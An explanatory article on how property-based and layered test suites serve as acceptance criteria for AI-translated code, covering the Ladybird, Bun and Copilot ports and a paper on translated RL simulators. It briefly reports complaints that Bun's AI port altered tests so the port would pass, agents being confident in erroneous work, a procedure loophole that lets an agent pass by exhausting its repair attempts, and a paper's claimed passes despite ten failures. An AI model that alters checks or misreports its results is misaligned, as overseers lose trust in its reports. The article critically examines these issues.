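# Property-based test suites as the acceptance criterion for AI-translated code

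## How is a translated program checked against its original?

Code translation means rewriting a program in another programming language, or for another framework, while keeping its behaviour the same. The original program is the *reference implementation*, and the translation should do the same thing as the original for any given input. Teams translate to make a program faster, or to leave a language in which memory errors are easy to make. The obstacle used to be that a large rewrite could occupy a team for a year or more while the program's users got nothing new.

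AI agents, which are language models that write code, run it and revise it with little supervision, have cut that cost sharply. In February 2026 the Ladybird browser project announced that it had moved part of its JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many memory errors. Kling (2026), in *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI*, described steering two coding agents with hundreds of small prompts. They produced about 25,000 lines in two weeks, work that would have taken Kling several months by hand. From the start, Kling required the Rust version's output to match the C++ version's byte for byte. The new parser had to build the same syntax tree, and the new compiler had to emit the same bytecode, the low-level instructions that the engine runs. The port caused no regressions on 52,898 tests from test262, the standard conformance suite for JavaScript, or on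 12,461 of Ladybird's own tests. Kling also browsed the web with both versions running in lockstep and compared their output on every script.

In May, Bun, a toolkit for running and packaging JavaScript, made a much larger move, from 535,496 lines of Zig, another low-level language, to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that up to 64 copies of the AI model Claude worked on the port at once, and that it was ready to merge after 11 days and cost about $165,000. Sumner estimates that three engineers who already knew the code would have needed a year to do the same job by hand. Anthropic, which makes Claude, owns Bun and employs Sumner, so he has an interest in that comparison. The size of the change is not in doubt, since heise's *AI Porting* also put it at a million rewritten lines.

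Larger companies have since translated their own products. GitHub ported the runtime of its coding assistant, Copilot, to 800,000 lines of Rust. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, wrote that a rewrite of that size would have been impractical before agents. The port took about 14.5 weeks and 128 batches of changes, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). Anthropic moved its Messages API, the service through which customers reach Claude, from Python to Rust. Claude wrote a first version of the core in about a week, but getting it ready for real traffic took months, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Used Claude to Rebuild Its API in Rust* (2026). Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) explains that, for a live system, generating the code has become easier than verifying it.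 Customers come to rely on quirks that no test covers, and it is hard to write a definition of "correct" that includes them all.

### Why tests decide

Reading the new code line by line is too slow for changes this large. At its fastest, the Bun port grew by about 1,300 lines a minute. A reviewer reading 500 lines an hour would need about 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, to get through the million lines that were merged, which would cancel out the time saved by translating with AI.

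Reading the code is also a poor way to catch expressions that look the same in both languages but mean different things, which are an easy mistake to make in translation. Bun's port caused 19 known regressions, all since fixed, and Sumner traced most of them to such expressions. One involved an assertion, a line that stops the program if some condition is false. In Bun's Zig code, the expression inside an assertion always runs, but in Rust, `debug_assert!` and everything inside it are removed from the release build, the version that users get. The original code had a necessary step inside an assertion (adding a file to the list that the development server watches for changes), and the port kept it there, so the debug build worked but the release build did not.

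Review is still useful. Kling asked several AI models to check the new code for mistakes. Sumner had separate copies of Claude look for mistakes, showing them only the changes. Sumner also read much of the new code side by side with the old. But the test suite was the deciding check. Sumner merged the port once every test passed on all six platforms, after first making sure that the tests were really running. The suite could check the port because it is written in TypeScript and tests Bun from outside, so it works the same way whatever language Bun is written in.

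That makes the check depend heavily on the tests. heise reported complaints that the port had altered some old tests so that the Rust version would pass. By Sumner's count, the port skipped or deleted no tests, but that doesn't rule out altered ones. Changing a test can also be legitimate. One old test passed only if Bun reported an error when reading a configuration file with tables nested 25,000 deep. The Rust parser used less stack memory and read the file without an error, so the test failed although nothing had gone wrong for users.

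Scientific software has the same bottleneck, and the stakes are higher when a wrong number looks plausible. OpenAI's *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (2026), a field report on eight projects mostly from the life sciences, found that agents often expressed confidence in work that contained clear errors. The most reliable checks compared the new program with an external reference, such as the exact output of an existing tool or simulated data whose true answer the researchers had fixed in advance. In *Kaizen*, a study of translated programs for high-performance computing, Ludwig and Anklesaria (2026) describe translations that compile, pass the developers' own tests and still produce wrong scientific results. Such errors often appear only for certain inputs, so a handful of examples can easily miss them. This is the practical reason to have a machine choose a large number of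 inputs.

### Property-based testing, step by step

In an ordinary test, a programmer picks an input, works out the right answer and checks that the program gives it. For example, sorting [1, 3, 2] should give [1, 2, 3]. The weakness is that a programmer who overlooked an odd case when writing the tests probably overlooked it in the code too, as Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues point out in *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*. A *property-based test* instead checks a *property*, a statement that should hold for every input in a described range, such as "the output is in ascending order". The computer then searches for an input that violates the property.

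*QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000) gave property-based testing its usual form, with a Haskell library of about 300 lines. Claessen and Hughes presented it as a combination of two fairly old ideas, random testing and using a specification to judge results, which they made practical for everyday use. Programmers have since rebuilt QuickCheck for dozens of languages, and the best-known descendant for Python is Hypothesis.

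A very small translation is enough to show the whole procedure. Suppose a Python program has a function that wraps an index around a ring of n cells, so that a step to the left from cell 0 arrives at cell n − 1. The body of the function is the expression `i % n`, the remainder when i is divided by n. A translator moving the program to C copies the expression unchanged, and the C compiler accepts it. Unfortunately the two languages disagree about the remainder of a negative number, because Python rounds the quotient down and C rounds it towards zero:

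- Python: i % n = i − n × floor(i / n)
- C: i % n = i − n × trunc(i / n)

For i = −1 and n = 5, the quotient i/n is −0.2. Python rounds it down to −1 and returns −1 + 5 = 4, the last cell of the ring, while C rounds it to 0 and returns −1, which is not a valid cell. A C program that then uses −1 as an array index reads the memory just before the array.

An engineer might try the C function on a few examples. In a ring of 5, index 3 should give 3, index 7 should give 2 and index 10 should give 0. All of these pass, because the two languages give the same result whenever the index i is zero or more.

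The property-based version begins with the property that, for every integer i and every positive n, the result lies between 0 and n − 1. Nobody has to work out the correct result for any particular i.

The *generator* is the code that produces the test inputs, so it determines which inputs are likely to be tried. If it draws i from 0 to 20, the faulty C function will pass however long the test runs. The first integer generator that Claessen and Hughes show draws from −20 to 20, and with n held at 5, 16 of the 41 possible values of i break the property. An engineer who chooses a generator is therefore also making an assumption about how people will use the function. Leaving out negative numbers assumes that no caller will ever supply one, which would be an odd assumption for a function whose main purpose is to handle a step left from zero.

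The library then runs the test by repeatedly drawing an input, calling the function and checking the property. QuickCheck stops after 100 successes by default, a number its inventors call rather arbitrary. It starts with small inputs and increases their size during the run. In the wrap example, the probability that 100 independent draws from −20 to 20 would all miss the fault is about 3 in 10²², so in practice the test fails at once.

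The last step is to make the failure readable. Suppose a wider generator first finds i = −743 and n = 58, for which C returns −47. This counterexample is valid but not very helpful, so the library *shrinks* it by trying simpler inputs and keeping any that still fail. Halving i to −371 still fails, and so does i = −1. With i at −1, the library can reduce n to 2. It stops there because i = 0 and n = 1 each give 0, which is in range. The engineer sees "i = −1, n = 2" and has a fair chance of guessing the cause immediately.

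Claessen and Hughes report that Andy Gill, an early user, added shrinking to QuickCheck, which lets it list smaller values similar to a failing one and retry the test on them. Hypothesis shrinks inputs differently. MacIver and Donaldson (2020), in *Test-case reduction via test-case generation*, explain that it simplifies the sequence of random choices from which the generator built the failing input, then generates a new input from the simplified sequence. Every candidate therefore comes from the generator and obeys its rules. In the wrap example, if the generator makes only positive values of n, shrinking can never reach n = 0 and report a division by zero unrelated to the translation.

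A generator can cover the right range and still produce mostly trivial inputs. Claessen and Hughes tested a function that inserts an element into a sorted list by generating random lists and discarding the unsorted ones. Long random lists are rarely sorted, so most of the lists that remained were short. In a run of 100 successful tests, 81 used a list with at most one element, and it is easy to write a wrong insertion function that works on those. In their tests of a program that matches logical formulas, more than 95% of the cases were trivial, even though every property passed. In both cases the remedy was a custom generator that builds suitable inputs directly. QuickCheck can also print how the inputs were distributed, which exposes the problem if the tester looks at it.

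A failed test does not always mean that the program is wrong. Claessen and Hughes found that the errors they uncovered were divided about equally among the test generators, the stated properties and the code. This proportion matters more now that agents write properties too. Maaz and colleagues had an agent read over 100 popular Python packages, infer properties from their code and documentation, and test them. The agent filed 984 bug reports. The researchers picked 50 for manual review, and 56% of those described real bugs. Among the reports ranked highest by a scoring scheme, 86% were valid. Only the maintainers could judge some failures. For example, the agent reported that a function for the date of Easter sometimes returned a day other than Sunday, and the maintainers replied that this was intended, because of a difference between calendars.

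### The kinds of check

An *oracle* is whatever settles whether an output is right, and finding one is often the hard part of testing. Claessen and Hughes reckoned that getting the specification right for the formula-matching program took perhaps more work than writing the program. A translation already has an oracle in the reference implementation, because both programs should give the same output for the same input. Other properties are also worth testing, and the common kinds differ in whether they need the reference.

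| Kind of check | What it compares | Example | Needs the reference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential test | Outputs of the reference and the translation on one input | For i = −1 and n = 5, Python gives 4 and C gives −1 | Yes |
| Invariant | One output with a fixed condition | The wrapped index lies between 0 and n − 1 | No |
| Metamorphic relation | Outputs for two related inputs | Wrapping i + n gives the same cell as wrapping i | No |
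| Round trip | An input with the result of an operation and its inverse | Encoding a value as text and decoding it returns the value | No |
| Comparison of distributions | Many outputs from each of two random programs | Two dice simulators have about the same average | Usually |

The differential test is the natural first choice for checking a translation, and it is about as old as QuickCheck. Gill used it when porting a text-formatting library from Haskell to Java. He wrote the library in Haskell, then wrote a second Haskell version that imitated how a Java program would work. He compared the two with QuickCheck and found three problems. He then translated the second version into Java and ran it on many of QuickCheck's inputs to see whether it agreed with both Haskell versions. Kling's lockstep browsing is also a differential test, but its inputs came from the web instead of a generator.

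A differential test is limited because it treats the reference as correct. For example, the function `numpy.random.wald` in the Python package NumPy draws random numbers from a distribution with only positive values. The agent of Maaz and colleagues tested that *invariant*, a condition that every output must meet, and found that the function sometimes returned negative numbers because the calculation lost precision. NumPy has since accepted a fix. A faithful translation of the old version, including its rounding, would have produced the same negative numbers and passed a differential test on every input, but a test of the invariant would have failed on both programs.

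People have to decide whether the translation should reproduce the error, which other software may depend on, or fix it. Kling put compatibility with the C++ engine first and called correctness "a close second", which makes sense for a port that has to run alongside the original for some time. A scientific group that plans to publish new results from the translation could reasonably put correctness first.

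A *metamorphic relation* is useful when nobody knows the correct output for any single input. Physicists may have no independent value for the energy of a simulated cluster of atoms, but they know that rotating the whole cluster should leave the energy unchanged, apart from rounding. The test computes the energy before and after a random rotation and compares the results. Ludwig and Anklesaria apply the idea to source code. Their tool alters a program's code in ways that should not change what it does, so the translations of all the variants should behave alike.

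In a *round trip*, the test performs an operation, undoes it and checks that the result matches the original input. Maaz and colleagues found a real fault this way in a library for Amazon's cloud service. A function was supposed to split a dictionary (a table of keys and values) into pieces, but it returned the first piece repeatedly. Putting the pieces back together did not give the original dictionary, so the test failed. A round trip misses errors that cancel out. If a translator swaps the same two fields in both the encoder and the decoder, the value returns intact, but no other program can read the encoded file.

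When a program uses random numbers, the test has to compare the distribution of the translation's outputs over many runs with the distribution of the original's. Python and Rust libraries generally turn the same seed, or starting value, into different streams of random numbers, so a correct translation of a simulator will usually disagree with the original on any single run. If the Python version of a dice simulator averages 3.50 over 10,000 rolls and the Rust version averages 3.49, the difference doesn't indicate a bug, because chance alone often produces a gap of 0.02 between two such averages. When theory gives the expected result, such as an average of 3.5 for a fair die, the test can compare the translation with that result instead of with the original program.

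A differential test needs the old program running somewhere, with its old libraries and perhaps its old hardware, so it can't be run once the team retires that program. Invariants, metamorphic relations and round trips need only the translation. They can stay in the test suite for as long as the new code is in use, and they remain useful when it gains features the original never had. But each covers only one aspect of the behaviour, which is one reason acceptance suites tend to combine several kinds of check.

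### Properties that are too weak

A single property may cover little of what a function should do. For a function that reverses a list, two obvious properties are that the output is as long as the input and that reversing a list twice gives back the original. If a translator produces a "reverse" function that merely copies its list, both properties still hold for every list, because a copy has the right length and copying twice gives back the original. No generator and no number of tests will therefore expose the mistake.

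A better choice of property exposes it immediately. Claessen and Hughes give these two laws, in which ++ joins two lists end to end:

- reverse [x] = [x]
- reverse (xs ++ ys) = reverse ys ++ reverse xs

The copying function obeys the law for single elements and breaks the law for joined lists. With xs = [1] and ys = [2], the left side is a copy of [1, 2], and the right side is [2] followed by [1]. Claessen and Hughes note that the two laws together fit no function except the true reverse. To see why, cut any list into single elements and apply the law for joined lists at each cut: reverse [a, b, c] becomes reverse [c] ++ reverse [b] ++ reverse [a], which is [c, b, a]. (The empty list takes care of itself. Joining it to itself changes nothing, so by the same law its reverse must be as long as twice its own length, and only a length of zero will do.)

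The same reasoning applies to the wrapped index. Checking that the result lies between 0 and n − 1 was enough to catch the error in the C translation, but a function that always returns 0 would also pass. Two other properties together determine the result for every integer. An index already between 0 and n − 1 is returned unchanged, and adding n to the index does not change the result. These are sufficient because repeatedly adding or subtracting n brings any integer into that range.

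Weak properties also appear outside textbook cases. The sorting test that Maaz and colleagues give as an example checks only that each element of the output is no larger than the next, so a function that always returned an empty list would pass. A second property, that the output contains exactly the elements of the input, would catch this error.

The differential test avoids this problem for a deterministic translation, provided that it compares the whole output. Requiring the same output as the reference rules out the copying function and the constant 0 as soon as the generator produces an input on which they differ from the original. The test does not cover inputs that the generator never produced, and no general procedure can decide for any two programs whether they agree on all inputs.

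## How does a layered test suite decide that a translation is finished?

Since no suite can try every input, a team needs an *acceptance criterion*, a stated condition for calling the translation finished and putting it to use. The obvious criterion is that all tests pass, which is meaningful only once the team has decided which tests to run and what to do when one fails. *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments* (Karten, Appapogu and Jin, 2026) gives the fullest published account of such a criterion for AI-translated code. In that work, an AI agent translated five simulators, and each one went through four levels of tests, ranging from single functions to trained players.

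### Simulators that run for thousands of steps

All five programs are *environments* for reinforcement learning, which trains an AI system by trial and error. An environment simulates a game or a physical system one step at a time. At each step, the AI system receives an observation, such as the positions of the ball and paddles in Pong, and chooses an action. The environment calculates what happens next and returns a new observation, a reward (a number that measures success) and a signal indicating whether the episode is over. The system picks its actions using a rule called its *policy*, which training gradually changes to earn more reward.

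The purpose of the translation is to speed up training. Karten and colleagues say the simulator takes up 50–90% of training time. Pokémon Showdown, a TypeScript server on which people play Pokémon battles online, ran at 681 steps a second in training. Their translation, PokeJAX, ran at 15.2 million. It uses JAX, a Python library that compiles numerical code for graphics processors, so it can run thousands of battles at once.

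A mistake in such a program rarely stays small, because the output of each step is the input to the next. If a physics simulator moves an object one millimetre too far on every step, the object is a metre out of place after 1,000 steps. Some errors also compound, and one that grows by 1% a step is about 21,000 times larger after 1,000 steps. In a battle game, one point of damage too few can leave a Pokémon standing that should have fainted, which changes the rest of the battle. None of these errors crashes the program, and the policy learns to play a slightly different game.

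Karten and colleagues require the two programs to return identical observations, rewards and end signals at every step, for any random seed and any sequence of actions. For physics they relax this to *ε-equivalence*, under which no output may differ by more than a stated tolerance ε.

### The four levels

The agent translates one module at a time, each after the modules it depends on. Level 1 (L1) tests check each module by itself. Karten and colleagues have the agent write these tests right after it translates the module. They call them property tests, using the term more loosely than QuickCheck's inventors did. For a Game Boy emulator, their sample L1 tests are ordinary examples with answers from the original program. Adding 60 and 18 must give 78, and adding 255 and 1 must give 0, because the register holds only eight bits, and must set the flags that record the overflow. For a physics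 simulator, some L1 tests are true invariants, such as the symmetry of a matrix. If a test fails, the agent uses the failure message to repair the module before moving on.

The L1 criterion also includes "100% module coverage", which seems to mean that every module has tests. It can't mean that the tests run every line, since they ran 96% of the measured lines in the physics simulator, 73% in Pong and 53% in PokeJAX.

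Level 2 (L2) tests check that modules work together. In the emulator, when the processor executes a 12-cycle instruction, the graphics unit must also advance by 12 cycles. Both modules can pass their own tests while their clocks drift apart, and this was the most common fault in the emulator's first translation. When an L2 test fails, the agent works out which module caused the failure and fixes it without breaking its L1 tests.

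Level 3 (L3) runs whole episodes, called *rollouts*, in both programs with the same seed and actions, and compares every output at every step. The translation passes when 100 episodes match exactly or, for the physics simulator, to within 0.001. Karten and colleagues chose 100 partly because no new class of bug appeared in PokeJAX after episode 47, though they concede that 100 episodes may be too few to test rare events adequately.

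An L3 failure shows the first step at which the programs disagree. In a sample repair prompt for the emulator, frames 0 to 846 match exactly, and in frame 847 one pixel differs from the original by a single bit. The prompt includes the processor's state just before that frame. The agent has to compare the next instruction in both programs, trace the wrong pixel back through video memory and fix the cause. After each fix, it must add an L1 or L2 test that would have caught the bug.

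Exact rollouts require both programs to draw the same random numbers in the same order, which is harder than giving them the same seed. The open-source project pkmn is writing a fast Pokémon engine in Zig that is meant to reproduce Showdown bug for bug. pkmn's *Testing* explains that Showdown's event system creates artificial ties in event order and draws random numbers to break them, so an engine with a different internal design soon stops matching Showdown's draws. The developers consider an exact match impossible without copying that design, so they compare their engine with a patched Showdown and document the cases where the two still diverge. They also run the comparison on a schedule with fresh random seeds, generating battles designed to cover as many different game effects as possible.

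Karten and colleagues, however, report that PokeJAX matched Showdown exactly in all 100 episodes. PokeJAX may reproduce the tie-breaking draws, the tests may feed both programs the same random numbers, or the 100 battles may have happened to avoid the difficult cases. The result would be strong evidence if PokeJAX reproduces the draws, but much weaker if the battles missed the difficult cases.

Level 4 (L4) trains a policy in one version and runs it in the other. If the two versions behave alike, the policy should earn about the same reward in both. A Pong policy trained in the C original averaged 28.01 in one version and 28.04 in the other. To judge whether such gaps are small enough, Karten and colleagues use *TOST* (two one-sided tests), which establishes equivalence only if it rejects a difference as large as a preset margin in both directions. The margin for Pong was 1.0. They report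 that all five translations pass. The physics simulator's pass is surprising because its scores have standard deviations of around 500 or more, against a margin of 100.

A trained policy is useful because it reaches states that random play doesn't. Someone pressing buttons at random in Pong will rarely keep up a long rally, so random rollouts barely test what happens late in one. But the test still misses bugs in states that the policy never reaches, because they can't affect its score. The PokeJAX policies were not strong players. Against a simple scripted opponent, the one trained in PokeJAX won 40.6% of its battles and the one trained in Showdown won 31.3%. Players this weak probably never set up the long combinations that experts use, so L4 would miss a bug in the rules behind them. Karten and colleagues acknowledge that the policy limits what the test can find, and they recommend repeating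 L4 as better policies become available.

A policy can also score equally in both versions even if they differ in states that it does reach. For example, a wrong pixel that the policy ignores would not change the reward. In the Game Boy emulator, policies for *Pokémon Red* earned nearly identical rewards in both versions. Karten and colleagues take this as confirmation that the translation is faithful to the pixel, but the exact match at L3 is better evidence of that.

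Even so, L4 requires more than some developers think feasible. In *JAXtari*, which describes new JAX versions of more than 45 Atari games, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) argue that minor implementation details or different random numbers are enough to stop a policy from transferring directly between independently built simulators. Their criterion is "learning task parity", meaning that training should follow a similar course in both versions and end with scores of the same order of magnitude. AI agents also check the code against the original game manuals, and people play the two versions side by side. A game could meet that standard despite faults that would fail L4. The task was also different, because the Atari games exist only as compiled programs, with no readable source code to translate.

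If L4 finds a gap, the agent diagnoses it, adds new L1 and L2 tests and starts again from the first level. Karten and colleagues' printed procedure caps the number of repair attempts at each of the first three levels, but it only says what to do when the agent reaches the cap at L1, which is to ask a person for help. At L2 and L3, an agent following the procedure literally would continue to the next level with tests still failing. This is probably a slip, because the written criteria require every test to pass. But an acceptance procedure has to cover the case where the agent gives up, or the agent can pass a level by using up its repair attempts.

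Once a translation passes L3, the agent rewrites it for speed and has to keep all the earlier tests passing as it does so.

### Five translations and their cost

The largest of the five programs is several hundred times the size of the smallest, and the same is true of their test suites. Each program also went through 100 rollouts at L3 and the policy transfers at L4.

| Translation | Original | New version | L1 tests | L2 tests | Cost of AI use |
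|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 225 lines of C | 318 lines of JAX, 235 of Rust | 6 | 3 | $0.05 |
| HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot | 245 lines, plus the MuJoCo physics engine | 1,202 lines of JAX | 48 | 12 | $3.26 |
| TCGJax, a Pokémon card game | 29,526 lines of Python | 4,235 lines of JAX | 20 | 24 | $4.98 |
| EmuRust, a Game Boy emulator | about 26,000 lines of C and Python | about 2,500 lines of Rust | 32 | 12 | under $10 |
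| PokeJAX, Pokémon battles | over 100,000 lines of TypeScript | 55,629 lines of JAX | 1,890 | 670 | about $6 |

These figures are charges for Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, the model behind the agent, and exclude the time people spent writing prompts and designing the tests. The PokeJAX figure is an extrapolation, because Karten and colleagues had cost logs for only five of its roughly 30 modules. Those five took the agent 63 rounds of work. The EmuRust figure is the general upper limit given in an earlier abstract of *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments* (2026), reproduced on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and papers. The revised version of May 2026 contains only the phrase "minimal compute cost".

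HalfCheetah looks small in the table because its 245 lines rely on MuJoCo for all the physics. The agent had to reimplement that physics, including how the robot's seven rigid parts exert forces on one another and what happens when a foot hits the ground. The agent wrote four versions of the contact-force code.

Karten and colleagues had no existing program to translate into TCGJax, so they collected the rules of the card game *Pokémon TCG Pocket* from the web, wrote a Python version and had the agent translate that into JAX. They kept the Python version private, so the agent can't have seen it in its training data. An early attempt applied the rules of a different card game, and the L1 tests together with a check of the rules exposed the mistake. A pass at L3 or L4 shows only that the JAX version agrees with the Python version, which may implement a rule of the real game incorrectly.

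### Where the bugs turned up

Karten and colleagues report that 68% of the bugs in PokeJAX were found at L1, 24% at L2 and 8% at L3. The levels run in order, so a bug presumably counts towards the lowest level that catches it. Full rollouts might well have exposed many of the L1 bugs too, but finding the cause would have taken longer. The 8% found at L3 are the best argument for that level, because the smaller tests had all missed them. The three shares add up to 100%, so L4 apparently caught no bugs.

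However, the reported shares of bugs exactly match each level's share of the tests, after rounding. PokeJAX has 2,783 tests across the first three levels, with 1,890 at L1 (67.9%), 670 at L2 (24.1%) and the remaining 223 at L3 (8.0%). The match could be a coincidence, but it would also occur if the team had written one test for every bug it found, or if someone had mislabelled the shares of tests as shares of bugs. Karten and colleagues don't give the number of bugs, so there is no way to tell, and the split is weak evidence about which level is most useful.

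### How a component test narrows the search

The stronger argument for layering is that a small test tells the agent where to look. In HalfCheetah, the central equation at each step is

M × a + c = f

Here a is the list of accelerations, and f lists the forces from the motors and the ground. The *mass matrix* M gives the force needed to produce each acceleration, including the force that accelerating one joint causes at another. The *bias force* c covers forces present even without acceleration, such as gravity and the Coriolis force, which arises when something moves outwards or inwards on a rotating part.

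If any part of the translated simulator is wrong, a rollout shows the robot in the wrong place, but the fault could be in the mass matrix M, the bias force c, the contact forces or the code that advances the simulation. Testing M alone narrows the search. A correct M is always symmetric, because the effect of joint 1 on joint 2 equals the effect of joint 2 on joint 1. If the translated M is not symmetric, the fault is in the few dozen lines that build it. Similarly, an absurdly large bias force suggests a fault in the code for c.

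Karten and colleagues cite these two tests, symmetry and a bound on the bias force, as examples of how L1 immediately caught errors such as a Coriolis force with the wrong sign. A simple case suggests that it can't always have been these two. Take a bead of mass 1 sliding outwards without friction along a light rod that turns freely. Let its distance from the pivot, its outward speed and its rate of rotation all be 1. The Coriolis term is then 2, and the rotation should slow at a rate of 2, as a spinning skater slows down when stretching out both arms. With the sign flipped, the rotation speeds up at the same rate. Three possible tests give these results:

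- Symmetry: M is the same in both versions, since the Coriolis term isn't part of it. The faulty code passes.
- Bound on the force: 2 and −2 are the same size. The faulty code passes.
- Conservation of energy: nothing pushes the bead or the rod from outside, so the total energy should stay at 1. With the flipped sign it rises at a rate of 4, and the faulty code fails.

A bound can catch a flipped sign when the force is a sum of several terms. For example, if the terms are 40 and −38, flipping the sign of the second changes the total from 2 to 78. But a pure change of sign passes both tests that the paper names, so another of HalfCheetah's 48 L1 tests may have caught the error. The symmetry test would still have helped by giving the agent less reason to suspect M.

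### Does layering make the difference?

To test the value of the hierarchy, Karten and colleagues gave the agent HalfCheetah again with only eight end-to-end tests. After 42 rounds over 35 minutes, it still had no working translation. It kept rewriting the code to process many robots at once and patching the simulation to keep it stable, but never isolated the errors in the physics. They report that the agent finished in five rounds with the full hierarchy of 69 tests, and conclude that layered testing is necessary for complex environments.

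The contrast between 42 and 5 rounds probably overstates the difference. The same paper reports 20 rounds and $3.26 for the complete HalfCheetah translation. The ablation's figures for the hierarchy are about a quarter of those, at five rounds and $0.82, and the agent went through four versions of the contact code. The five rounds may well be an average per version, in which case the fair comparison is 42 rounds against 20.

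Rounds are a poor unit of comparison in any case, because their cost varied so much between the two runs. The agent with eight tests failed after many small rounds that cost about 0.4 cents each and $0.17 in total. The run with the full hierarchy spent about 16 cents on each of its five rounds, or roughly five times as much overall. Nobody knows what the agent with eight tests would have done with an equal budget.

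The two suites also differ in size, and an agent with 69 tests gets more information than an agent with eight, however the tests are arranged. A better experiment would compare 69 end-to-end tests with 69 layered ones. It would also repeat each condition several times, because agents' results vary a great deal between runs and between models. With the full suite, Claude Opus 4.6 needed six rounds for HalfCheetah, while Gemini needed 20. Karten and colleagues appear to have run each condition only once.

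In the other ablation, on Pong, the end-to-end tests were enough. The agent finished in 15 rounds and 8.4 minutes without the hierarchy, and in 13 rounds and 3.5 minutes with it, at a cost of about five cents either way. So the claim that the hierarchy is "necessary" rests on one failed attempt at one program. The claim that component tests make faults easier to find is much more believable, because the bead and the mass matrix show why they should. A team translating a physics engine would be sensible to write them, but we can't tell from this experiment how much they save.

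### Passing with ten failures

Karten and colleagues state that all five environments pass all levels. Their final count of tests, however, lists 508 passes out of 518:

| Program | Passed | Total | Reason given for failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmuRust (listed as EmuRustGBA) | 218 | 218 | |
| HalfCheetah | 136 | 140 | Rounding in float32, a less precise number format than float64 |
| PokeJAX | 90 | 95 | None |
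| TCGJax | 50 | 50 | |
| CartPole | 9 | 9 | |
| Pong | 5 | 6 | A statistical test sensitive to sample size |
| All | 508 | 518 | |

The total doesn't match the five translations because it includes CartPole, a sixth environment in which the policy balances a pole on a cart, and covers only 95 of PokeJAX's 2,783 tests. It doesn't show whether the other 2,688 passed.

Timing may explain part of the contradiction. Karten and colleagues explain that the count includes variants of tests and regression tests that they added after the translations were finished. HalfCheetah had 69 tests at that point, all of which passed, and has 140 now. A program can pass its acceptance suite and later fail a new test. They also say that all "core" tests pass, but don't define "core".

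That explanation doesn't work for Pong, which has six tests in both counts. Gemini's translation passes all six in one of the paper's tables and five in another, and according to a note, the same test fails for both Gemini's and Claude's versions. A test that relies on random samples can pass on one run and fail on another, which would explain the discrepancy but would also make a single passing run a weak criterion.

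PokeJAX's five failures are the most troubling. The notes explain why the coverage tool can't measure most of the compiled code, but they don't explain the failures. Rounding is an unlikely cause, because the program's outputs are supposed to match exactly. The cause could be as trivial as an outdated expected value in the tests, or it could be several broken rules that never came up in the 100 rollouts or in the games of a weak policy. L3 and L4 could pass in either case, so their clean results don't show that the failures are harmless.

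Waiving a failed test can be right, as it was with Bun's test of deeply nested files, but each waiver replaces a test result with a person's judgment. The acceptance criterion is then only as strong as that person's check of the reason for the waiver. Some reasons are easy to check. If float32 caused HalfCheetah's four failures, they should disappear when the same code runs in float64. Pong's should likewise disappear with a suitable sample size, if sample size was the cause. Neither rerun is recorded in the notes.

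Yu (2026), in *PokaiTrainer*, reports failures in a way that asks readers to take less on trust. Yu built another Pokémon engine and compared it with Showdown on 500 random opening turns. The engines first disagreed on 6 turns, which revealed four bugs. After the repairs, they agreed on 499. Yu still quotes the first result, about 99%, as the estimate of how well the engines match, because the same 500 turns had guided the repairs. Yu uses the second result only to check that old bugs haven't returned, and still counts the remaining failure. Yu also separates stronger from weaker kinds of agreement. On 527 recorded battles between people, the visible state of the game matched after all 3,452 turns, but the engine reproduced Showdown's full sequence of events on only about 80% of them.

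Readers can use those figures to decide whether the match is good enough for their use. Training a policy may need only the visible state to match, whereas a program that replays Showdown's logs would need the events to match as well. A plain "pass" doesn't give readers enough information to decide, particularly if it comes with exceptions.

The May 2026 revision of *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments*, which appears to be the latest, doesn't explain the PokeJAX failures. Karten and colleagues say that their prompts, methods and results are detailed enough for others to repeat the translations with a coding agent, but that would produce new code with its own bugs and wouldn't show what is wrong with the old code. There seems to be no public repository of the translations or their tests. The paper's Hugging Face page linked no models, datasets or demos in April 2026,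 though code is often hosted elsewhere. Until the code is released, outsiders can't rerun PokeJAX's five failing tests to find out what they check.

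## What does a passing suite establish about equivalence?

People call two programs "equivalent" in at least five senses. Even if every test in a suite passes, with no waivers, the tests may support equivalence in one sense and be poor evidence for it in another.

### Five meanings of "equivalent"

| Meaning | What it requires | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Same output on every input | Both programs stop on the same inputs and return the same results | Speed, memory use and side effects |
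| Same output on permitted inputs | The same, but only for inputs that the team allows | Also the handling of forbidden inputs, including error messages |
| ε-equivalence | No compared output differs by more than ε | Also any difference smaller than ε |
| Same distribution of outputs | Over many runs, each result is equally likely in both programs | Which result a particular run or seed gives |
| Same results for the intended use | A stated task turns out equally well with either program | Everything that the task doesn't depend on |

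Computability theorists use the strictest meaning of equivalence. According to *17.11 Rice's Theorem*, a page of computer science notes, two programs are equivalent if they halt on exactly the same inputs and give the same result whenever they halt. This definition ignores running time, so a program that takes a century can be equivalent to one that takes a second. That suits Karten and colleagues, who wanted a faster program and whose JAX version of Pong trained policies 42 times as fast as the C original. It wouldn't suit the maker of a heart monitor, which has to respond in time. The definition also ignores memory use, although PokeJAX takes about 28 GB of graphics memory to run its largest batches of battles.

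A *side effect* is anything a program does besides returning a result, such as writing a file. The release build of Bun's port was missing one, the step that added a file to a watch list. A differential test can detect differences in side effects and error messages only if the team records both and compares them as outputs.

Restricting the claim to permitted inputs is often sensible. Wrapping an index around a ring of n cells has no meaning when n is 0. Python stops with an error in that case, while the C standard lets the program do anything. A team can exclude n = 0, but then someone has to make sure that no caller supplies it. PokeJAX also omits some modules that handle what Karten and colleagues call minor edge cases in the rules, so they can claim equivalence at most in battles where those rules never come up.

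ε-equivalence has an awkward feature that exact agreement lacks, which is that small differences can add up along a chain of versions. If a team rewrites a simulator five times and compares each version only with the one before, every comparison can pass at a tolerance of 0.001 while the last version is 0.005 away from the original. It is safer to compare every version with the original.

A test that compares the distribution of each output separately can also pass an incorrect translation. For example, if a simulator rolls two dice and its translation rolls one and reports it twice, each reported die is fair but the total is never odd, so the test has to compare the pairs to detect the error.

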